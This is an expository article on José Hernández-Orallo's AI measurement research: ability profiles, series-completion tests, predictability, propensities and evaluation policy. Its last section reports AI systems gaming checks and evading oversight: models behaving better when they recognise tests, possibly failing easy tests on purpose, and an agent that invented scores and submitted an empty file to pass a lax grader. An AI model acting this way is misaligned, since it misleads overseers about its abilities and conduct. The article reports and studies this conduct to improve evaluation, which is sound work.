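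The method in the fourth row of the table predicts success fairly well using only how unusual an item is, how long it takes and how easy it is to guess. This is perhaps the most awkward result for benchmark designers. Zhou and colleagues conclude that many popular benchmarks do not measure what their designers claim.

The ability profiles also separate the effects of model size and extended reasoning, which an overall score combines. Knowledge depended mostly on size. Models that reason at length before answering did better at logic, mathematics and abstraction and, more surprisingly, at modelling other minds.

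### Objections to ADeLe

The ratings could be unreliable because a language model produces them. As a check, five people rated a sample of 900 items and reached a consensus by the Delphi method, in which raters revise their judgements over several rounds. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect and 0.7 is usually good enough, compared with 0.83 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.74 for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The five people's agreement with one another before the consensus averaged 0.83. DeepSeek-V3's ratings predict success almost as well as GPT-4o's, so the method does not depend on one particular rater.

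GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested, so it might have underrated the items it would get wrong. Zhou and colleagues measured the correlation between its disagreements with people and its failures, which averaged −0.06 but ranged from −0.35 for attention to +0.38 for applied sciences. Some of that variation is probably chance, since there were only about 50 items per rubric, but the check does not settle whether GPT-4o underrated the items it failed.

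The choice of 18 dimensions is harder to defend. The team adapted the cognitive ones from earlier taxonomies in human psychology, animal cognition and AI, and they accept that every taxonomy reflects a culture. Six ratings predict nearly as well as 19, but the team argues that the best six depend on the models and the benchmarks. Logical reasoning, for example, is the second most useful rating for Llama models but is not among the top ten for a family of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. That is a good reason to keep all the dimensions for now, but it does not show that these 18 are the right ones. So few items require spatial reasoning or reasoning about other minds that the data can hardly test those scales.

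The "dominant demand" rule also makes abilities less independent of the items than the preprint suggests. An item at level 4 for natural sciences may also have several other demands at level 4, so a battery with purer items could produce a different curve. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this.

The scales have no upper limit, but the battery groups all items at level 5 and above together, and o1 already got 84 per cent of the items right. To fit the curves, the team assumes that success falls to zero at level 20, so any ability estimate above 5 relies partly on that assumption. Measuring stronger models properly requires harder items with answers that someone can check.

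### A weak examiner for strong models

C-test ONE is meant to supply such items. Producing a series from a rule is much easier than finding the rule from the series, so an examiner can set problems it could not solve itself. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, published in October 2026, Hernández-Orallo uses this difference to have a small language model test much stronger ones.

The language model replaces the minimal processor of 1998 as the reference machine. Programs are now descriptions in ordinary English, and their length depends on how predictable the model finds them. A description to which the model gives a probability of 1 in 2^n costs n bits. "The kings and queens of England" is therefore a short program, although the list it produces is long. Difficulty is a conditional form of Levin's Kt:

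Kt(continuation | series) = min over descriptions p that lead the model to the right continuation of [cost(p | series) + log₂ tokens(p)]

Tokens, the word fragments that the model produces while it works, replace processor steps. "Conditional" means that the model is given the start of the series first, so the description only needs to supply what isn't already obvious from it. If the model continues the series without help, the description adds nothing and only the token term remains.

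One item shows how the pipeline works, with Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter open model, as the reference machine:

1. A composer, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, invents a rule: alternate between Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week. The series begins 1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday. A verifier runs the rule several times to check that it always gives the same series.
2. The series must be unquestionable. The cheapest full description costs 131.5 bits, and any rival within 20.6 bits of it counts as a serious alternative. After five terms, "repeat these five terms" costs 138.9 bits, so the item fails. After 13 terms the cheapest rival costs 165 bits, and the item passes.
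3. Qwen3-14B has to certify the item by producing the next 20 terms. Without help it returns to "sweet" after the four tastes it has seen. With the hint "5 basic tastes" it succeeds. The hint costs 31.6 bits and the run takes 1,184 tokens, which adds 10.2 bits, so the difficulty is 41.8.
4. Each examinee sees the same 13 terms and has three attempts at the next five, all of which must be right. The twelve examinees succeeded in 14 of their 36 attempts. The usual mistake was the one Qwen3-14B had made, forgetting umami.

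Step 2 uses the complexity a description has when the model cannot see the series. If the model could see it, a description that copied the series would have almost no complexity, and no item would pass.

A much harder item, at 303 bits, cycles through the snooker balls and attaches a number to each. For the fourth term, brown, worth 4 points, the rule multiplies 4 by 4, squares the result to get 256, adds the digits to get 13, adds 4 to get 17, and reverses the digits to get 71. If the reversed number is even, the rule halves it. Qwen3-14B could apply the rule only when given all of it. No examinee continued the sequence correctly, though nearly all got the colours right.

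### Results of the first exam

The composer generated 151 items. Of these, 107 were valid, 71 were unquestionable under Qwen3-14B and 51 were certified. The twelve examinees ranged from two small open models to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Their success fell as calculated difficulty rose:

| Difficulty (bits) | Items | Success, all twelve | Success, six strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
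| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

The rank correlation between difficulty and success is −0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.87 to −0.67. This result is much firmer than that of the preliminary 1998 trial.

Hernández-Orallo compared the models' abilities, again defined as the difficulty level at which they succeed 50 per cent of the time, with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale and is produced by the research group Epoch AI. For the ten examinees that the index covers, the rank correlation is +0.76, which suggests that series completion reflects something broader than skill at series. But ordinary benchmarks can already rank these models, so the correlation provides no evidence about abilities beyond the range of those benchmarks.

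The test's main appeal is its range of difficulty. The fitted success rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest examinee, falls below one third at 190 bits, and the hardest item is at 380 bits. Hernández-Orallo calls the interval between these two points a "supra-intelligence window", where a weak examiner can still set problems that the strongest examinee mostly fails.

Only ten items lie in the window. GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of them on most of its attempts, and the 95 per cent interval for that rate runs from 3 to 56 per cent, so its true rate could well be above a third. Two of the ten are also rated too difficult, because Qwen3-14B needed descriptions that spelled out lists such as the days of the week or the colours of the rainbow. The six strongest models solved these two items on 78 and 61 per cent of attempts. All twelve models, though, failed five of the ten items on every attempt. The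 window looks real, but its edges are uncertain, and OpenAI already had a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, that was not tested.

### Does the theory earn its place?

Kt's distinctive feature is its term for running time, which so far contributes almost nothing. Without it, the correlation is −0.78, and even the number of characters in the composer's original rule gives −0.68. Hernández-Orallo attributes the small effect of running time to the limit of 12,000 tokens per run, which keeps the time term below 14 bits, while descriptions can take hundreds. He expects time to matter more when agents work through long tasks. For now, the results support using a language model to measure how many bits a description takes, but they do not show that Levin's formula is better than a simpler one.

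The results help with the old problem of the reference machine. Hernández-Orallo repeated the analysis with the smaller Qwen3-8B and with Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. Individual difficulties changed a great deal. One item's difficulty was 50 bits under Qwen3-14B, 114 under Qwen3-8B and 128 under Phi-4. But the ranking of the twelve examinees was nearly the same under all three machines, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.99. The choice of machine also affects how well the test works. Qwen3-8B certified only 32 items, and its correlation between difficulty and success was −0.53. All ten items above 190 bits depend on Qwen3-14B alone.

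Another objection is that some short rules are impossible to guess but would count as easy under Kt. For example, "Encrypt the counting numbers with this key" takes few bits to state, but its output looks random. Hernández-Orallo replies that items of this kind fail certification because Qwen3-14B has no program interpreter and cannot do the encryption itself. This safeguard depends on the model's limitations, so a stronger reference machine might certify such items.

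The content is also narrow, since all the items are series in English, mostly about Western culture. Other language models could supply items about other cultures. Hernández-Orallo suggests small games as a next step, with difficulty based on the solution, the approach he had favored since the anYnt experiments.

### The dispute with SuperARC

Hernández-Orallo's paper also criticises SuperARC, a rival test that Alberto Hernández-Espinosa, Hector Zenil and two colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2026. SuperARC likewise builds on algorithmic information theory and uses sequences of increasing complexity. Hernández-Orallo writes that it revisits much of the original C-test programme, including the idea that compression is comprehension. He objects that it has a fixed stock of mostly binary sequences and does not require unquestionability, so a model may give a reasonable continuation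 that the test marks as wrong. SuperARC's main finding is that language models asked for the pattern behind a sequence mostly return the equivalent of "print the sequence". He considers this unsurprising given the sequences used.

Anyone could test the technical objection about rival continuations by searching SuperARC's items for equally short alternatives. The disagreement over content is about what to measure. SuperARC treats shared cultural knowledge as contamination and uses binary strings to keep it out, which makes sense for testing pattern-finding on its own. C-test ONE deliberately includes that knowledge, so a model can fail the Michelin item simply because it does not come up with umami.

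## Why he thinks measurement matters for AI safety, 2019–2026

Hernández-Orallo wants to measure AI for practical as well as scientific reasons, because people can't judge whether AI systems are safe to use unless they know what the systems can do and where they will fail. In an undated statement for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, he calls this knowledge "key to understanding their possibilities and risks". He adds that new kinds of intelligence may be very different from ours, so we need to learn what their capabilities and behaviour mean.

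From 2019 Hernández-Orallo helped run two annual workshop series at mainstream AI conferences, SafeAI at AAAI and AISafety at IJCAI. He also lists a November 2022 talk for the UN's telecommunication agency, "Don't Trust Your AI System: Model Its Validity Instead", a title that sums up his position.

### GPT-4 and two open letters

In 2022 OpenAI hired about 50 academics and other experts as a "red team" to look for dangerous behaviour in GPT-4 before its release. Hernández-Orallo and Lexin Zhou, later the first author of the ADeLe paper, both took part. Murgia (2023), in *OpenAI's red team*, reports that the testers spent 10 to 40 hours each on the model, and that most of those she interviewed earned about $100 an hour. OpenAI used their findings to retrain GPT-4. Hernández-Orallo told Murgia that the system was "frozen", with no memory and no further learning, and asked what would happen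 if it had access to the internet, a question that tests of the frozen model could not answer.

In 2023 he signed two open letters. One, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, proposed pausing AI development for at least six months (Martínez, 2023, *Could We Stop Breaking Things With AI?*). The other was a short statement from the Center for AI Safety on the risk of extinction from AI. Its signatories also included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind (Roose, 2023, *Los líderes del sector advierten sobre el 'riesgo de extinción'*).

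*A questionable pause in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 opinion article in the Spanish newspaper El País, criticized the pause letter. It warned against "sensationalistic apocalypticism" and wanted regulators to concentrate on abusive practices and the social harm that AI companies were already causing. Hernández-Orallo does not think anyone has to choose between addressing catastrophic risks and existing harms. In the 2024 interview *Let's Talk AI with José Hernández-Orallo*, he discusses both with Steffen and argues that they are connected because dealing with either requires a better understanding of AI.

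In the same interview, he says that existential risks from AI are not necessarily very probable, but he worries that nobody can estimate their probability. Scientists can do this for asteroids because large ones have hit the Earth before, roughly once every 100 million years, but AI has no such record. He is less concerned about machines escaping control than about people disagreeing over whether to create other kinds of mind and give them rights. His main concern is that people's mental abilities will waste away if machines do their thinking. He calls himself an optimist. These priorities are unusual for someone who signed a statement about extinction, but his argument for worrying about existential risk only requires its probability to be unknown.

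In the interview, Hernández-Orallo also links measurement to trust. For him, trusting a machine means knowing where to expect a good result and where not to, and too much trust is more dangerous than too little. Ordinary users can't judge alone where a system will do well, since they would often need more knowledge than the system has. He therefore proposes an "assessor", a separate model that predicts when a system will fail, as the random forests in the ADeLe study do.

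### What "predictable" means

Zhou, Casares and colleagues turn this idea into a research programme in *Predictable artificial intelligence*. The paper, whose last author is Hernández-Orallo, appeared as a preprint in October 2023 and in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in January 2026. It defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate a system's "validity", meaning measurable outcomes such as correct answers or safe journeys.

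Passengers in a self-driving car need to know whether it will get them there safely, but they don't need to know every turn of the wheel in advance. Similarly, a speech written by a language model may surprise everyone and still be predictably free of offensive content. The aim of predicting only properties like these answers part of a general objection from Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), who point in *Artificial intelligence* to theoretical and practical limits on predicting what AI systems produce.

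The paper's main example has six driving systems, each of which succeeds 62.5 per cent of the time on average. One fails more as roads get more winding, another as fog gets thicker, and two show no simple pattern. The average is the same for all six, so Zhou and colleagues define a separate quantity:

unpredictability = min over available predictors of [expected loss of the predictor's forecasts]

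The loss can be the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Suppose one car always completes five of eight equally common routes and never completes the other three. A predictor given the route can forecast every result correctly, so its loss is 0. A second car has a 62.5 per cent chance of success on every route, so the best forecast is always 0.625 and the expected loss is 0.625 × 0.375² + 0.375 × 0.625² ≈ 0.23. Only the first car's owner can avoid failures by keeping to the five good routes.

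According to the paper, trust, liability, control, alignment and safety all depend on predictability. A court has to ask whether anyone could have foreseen an accident. A human driver can take over in difficult conditions only with enough warning. A car can reject a trip if the estimated risk is too high, provided the estimate is accurate.

These are good reasons to prefer the more predictable of two equally capable systems. But Zhou and colleagues also make the stronger claim that researchers should put predictability ahead of performance, though they admit that a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. One of their examples understates how predictable a nearly useless program can be. They give a predictability of 0.20 to a program that sends complaints at random to one of five departments. By the paper's definition the figure should be 0.80, because anyone who always forecasts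 a mistake will be right four times out of five.

Zhou and colleagues recommend trading some accuracy for predictability. In one study of data preparation by language models, rejecting requests that an assessor predicted would fail raised the share of correct results from 55.2 to 69.2 per cent and lost only 1.5 per cent of the correct answers, which is clearly worthwhile. The choice is harder in the Animal-AI Olympics, where the entrant Sparklemotion was more accurate than Juohmaru but much less predictable. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Juohmaru could be preferable. That would depend on how serious a failure is, and they offer no general rule for how much accuracy to give up.

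### Too little or too much

Even a perfect measure of an AI system's capabilities would not show how it will behave. A model with the skill to manipulate people may have little tendency to do so. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, by Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, was first posted in February 2026 with Hernández-Orallo as last author. It addresses this gap by measuring propensities, or what a system tends to do.

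More ability never makes success less likely, so the usual curve only rises. Propensities need a different curve. One of the paper's examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one goes for the $500, and both miss the best option. Each item therefore has a band of suitable propensities, with a lower limit l and an upper limit u:

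P(success) = σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ)) / σ(a′r)²

θ is the system's propensity, r is half the width of the band and σ is the S-shaped function from item response theory. The first factor falls when the system has too little of the propensity, and the second when it has too much. Dividing by σ(a′r)² makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the band. The steepness a′ equals a + e^(1/r) − 1, which gives narrow bands steeper sides and keeps the probability near 0.5 at both limits. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the formula becomes the ordinary ability curve.

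For the choice of gambles, the band of risk aversion runs from −3 to 1. GPT-4o's measured risk aversion is −1.34, and the formula with a = 1 gives it a 0.99 chance of choosing well. Llama 3.2, at −2.79, is close to the reckless end and has a 0.63 chance. A small DeepSeek model, at 1.10, is slightly too cautious and has a 0.49 chance.

The researchers built about 250 multiple-choice questions for each of four propensities: preferring red to blue, risk aversion, extraversion or introversion, and "ultracrepidarianism", the habit of answering beyond one's knowledge. They kept the questions easy so that mistakes would reflect tendencies and not a lack of ability. GPT-4.1 rated the band for each question. Twelve models then answered under instructions that pushed them towards one of seven levels, from −3 to +3, and again without instructions. The correlation between the instructed level and the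 measured propensity was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, but for introversion it was that high in only 4 of the 12 models.

To see whether propensities improve prediction, the team used 360 questions about supplied texts, half of which the texts did not answer. They started with an assessor that used ADeLe's 18 ability and knowledge demands. Adding ultracrepidarianism raised its average AUROC by 0.016 to 0.019, depending on how the models had been instructed. The team also tried six existing benchmarks that nobody had designed to test propensities:

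| Benchmarks | Gain in AUROC | Models that improved | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| New to the assessor | 0.019 | 10 of 12 | 0.0068 |
| Already familiar | 0.0015 | 8 of 12 | 0.38 |

The paper provides a sound way to measure tendencies, but so far only modest evidence that doing so improves predictions. The gain on new benchmarks is probably real but small, and the experiments leave out the tendencies that matter most for safety, such as deception. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect tendencies to matter more when AI agents carry out long tasks or deal with other agents, but they have not yet tested this.

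### A newsletter, a course and advice to regulators

Hernández-Orallo has also tried to build evaluation as a profession. His monthly AI Evaluation Digest grew out of a Google group and moved to the newsletter platform Substack in January 2024. It had reached 2,000 subscribers by the *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* (Hernández-Orallo, Romero and colleagues, 2026). He also founded the International Programme on AI Evaluation: Capabilities and Safety, whose first students finished their team projects in May 2026. Safe and Trusted AI's *Exploring the Science of AI Evaluation*, a participant's account, says the programme chose 40 fellows from more than 600 applicants.

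Demand for such people comes partly from European law. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate systemic risks, and a Code of Practice sets out how they can comply. Hernández-Orallo supports the code and submitted two rounds of suggested improvements. In July 2026, UPV's *European AI Law* (2026) announced his selection for a renewable 24-month term on the 60-member scientific panel that advises the EU's AI Office. The panel advises on classifying and evaluating models and can alert the office to new risks. He said he would try to move its work towards "anticipating the risks posed by frontier systems and future superintelligence".

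He also co-wrote, with 21 others, a February 2026 article in *Science* about how much testing regulators can fairly demand. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) starts from the EU principle that a measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. An evaluation is suitable if it provides real information about the risk, necessary if no cheaper or less intrusive evaluation is equally informative, and balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit.

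They recommend starting with cheap tests and moving to more demanding ones only when the results are unclear or worrying. To assess the risk that criminals will use AI to find unknown software flaws, a regulator could begin with HonestCyberEval, which gives the model the section of code that contains the flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to find such flaws in the real world, but success is only weak evidence that it could. The regulator could then require BountyBench, which is more realistic, or CyberGym, which covers more flaws and appears to cost the most.

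They mainly ask researchers to document how informative and how burdensome each evaluation is, and to compare it with the alternatives. There is no agreed way to do this yet, so regulators will have to rely on judgement. The tests may not be good enough either. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) calls the state of the field "dangerously flawed".

In November 2026 Hernández-Orallo received the Aritmel national informatics prize from Spain's scientific computing society and the BBVA Foundation. In the press release from VRAIN (2026), which misprints the year as 2025, he says that the opportunities of AI outweigh the risks "if we do things well". He wants reasonable regulation that does not limit growth but is introduced before a disaster happens. He points to problems that already exist in cybersecurity and could spread to biological security. He praises the EU's leadership but thinks its efforts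 are not enough without agreements between the major powers, because competing countries may neglect safety. His emphasis, at least, has moved some way from the moratorium in the pause letter.

### When tests mislead

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it does in real use. The *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* reports that models increasingly recognise tests, which could invalidate the results. It also describes a proposal by the evaluation group Apollo Research to give outside testers access to the models' internal workings. Propensity scores are especially vulnerable because they are based on a model's answers, so a model that acts prudently only during tests will be scored as prudent. The step-by-step approach in *Science* has a similar weakness, since a model that deliberately failed the simpler first test might never face the harder ones.

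Systems also change after release. Hernández-Orallo co-wrote *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, whose abstract on PhilPeople criticises evaluators for treating AI systems as "frozen artefacts" when many now adapt to experience. One possible remedy, described in the May Digest, is to let a system accumulate experience in a sandbox before release and then use monitors to forecast how it will develop. This does not address systems that hide their behaviour from testers.

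Another objection is Goodhart's law, the idea that a good measure stops being good once people make it a target. The *2024 December "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024) said that the ARC-AGI puzzles were bound to saturate soon after their makers added "AGI" to the name and offered $1 million in prizes. In a more extreme case from the May 2026 issue, an AI agent invented scores and submitted an empty file after noticing that a grading program only checked whether its results looked valid. Keeping test items secret helps with this problem. The same issue reports that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro competitive on the benchmarks its developer had published, but weaker on a set CAISI had held back.

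Better measurement can also speed up AI development, because a profile of a model's weakest abilities shows its developer what to improve. Developers have an interest in this research. OpenAI funds Hernández-Orallo's work on predictable AI, and a Microsoft grant supported the propensities paper. He complained to Steffen that companies already make models more capable by scaling them up, without understanding what they are building. This suggests that withholding better measurements might not slow them much. That is plausible for progress that comes from scale alone, but less so for progress that comes from fixing specific weaknesses, because a developer could use a detailed list of them straight away.
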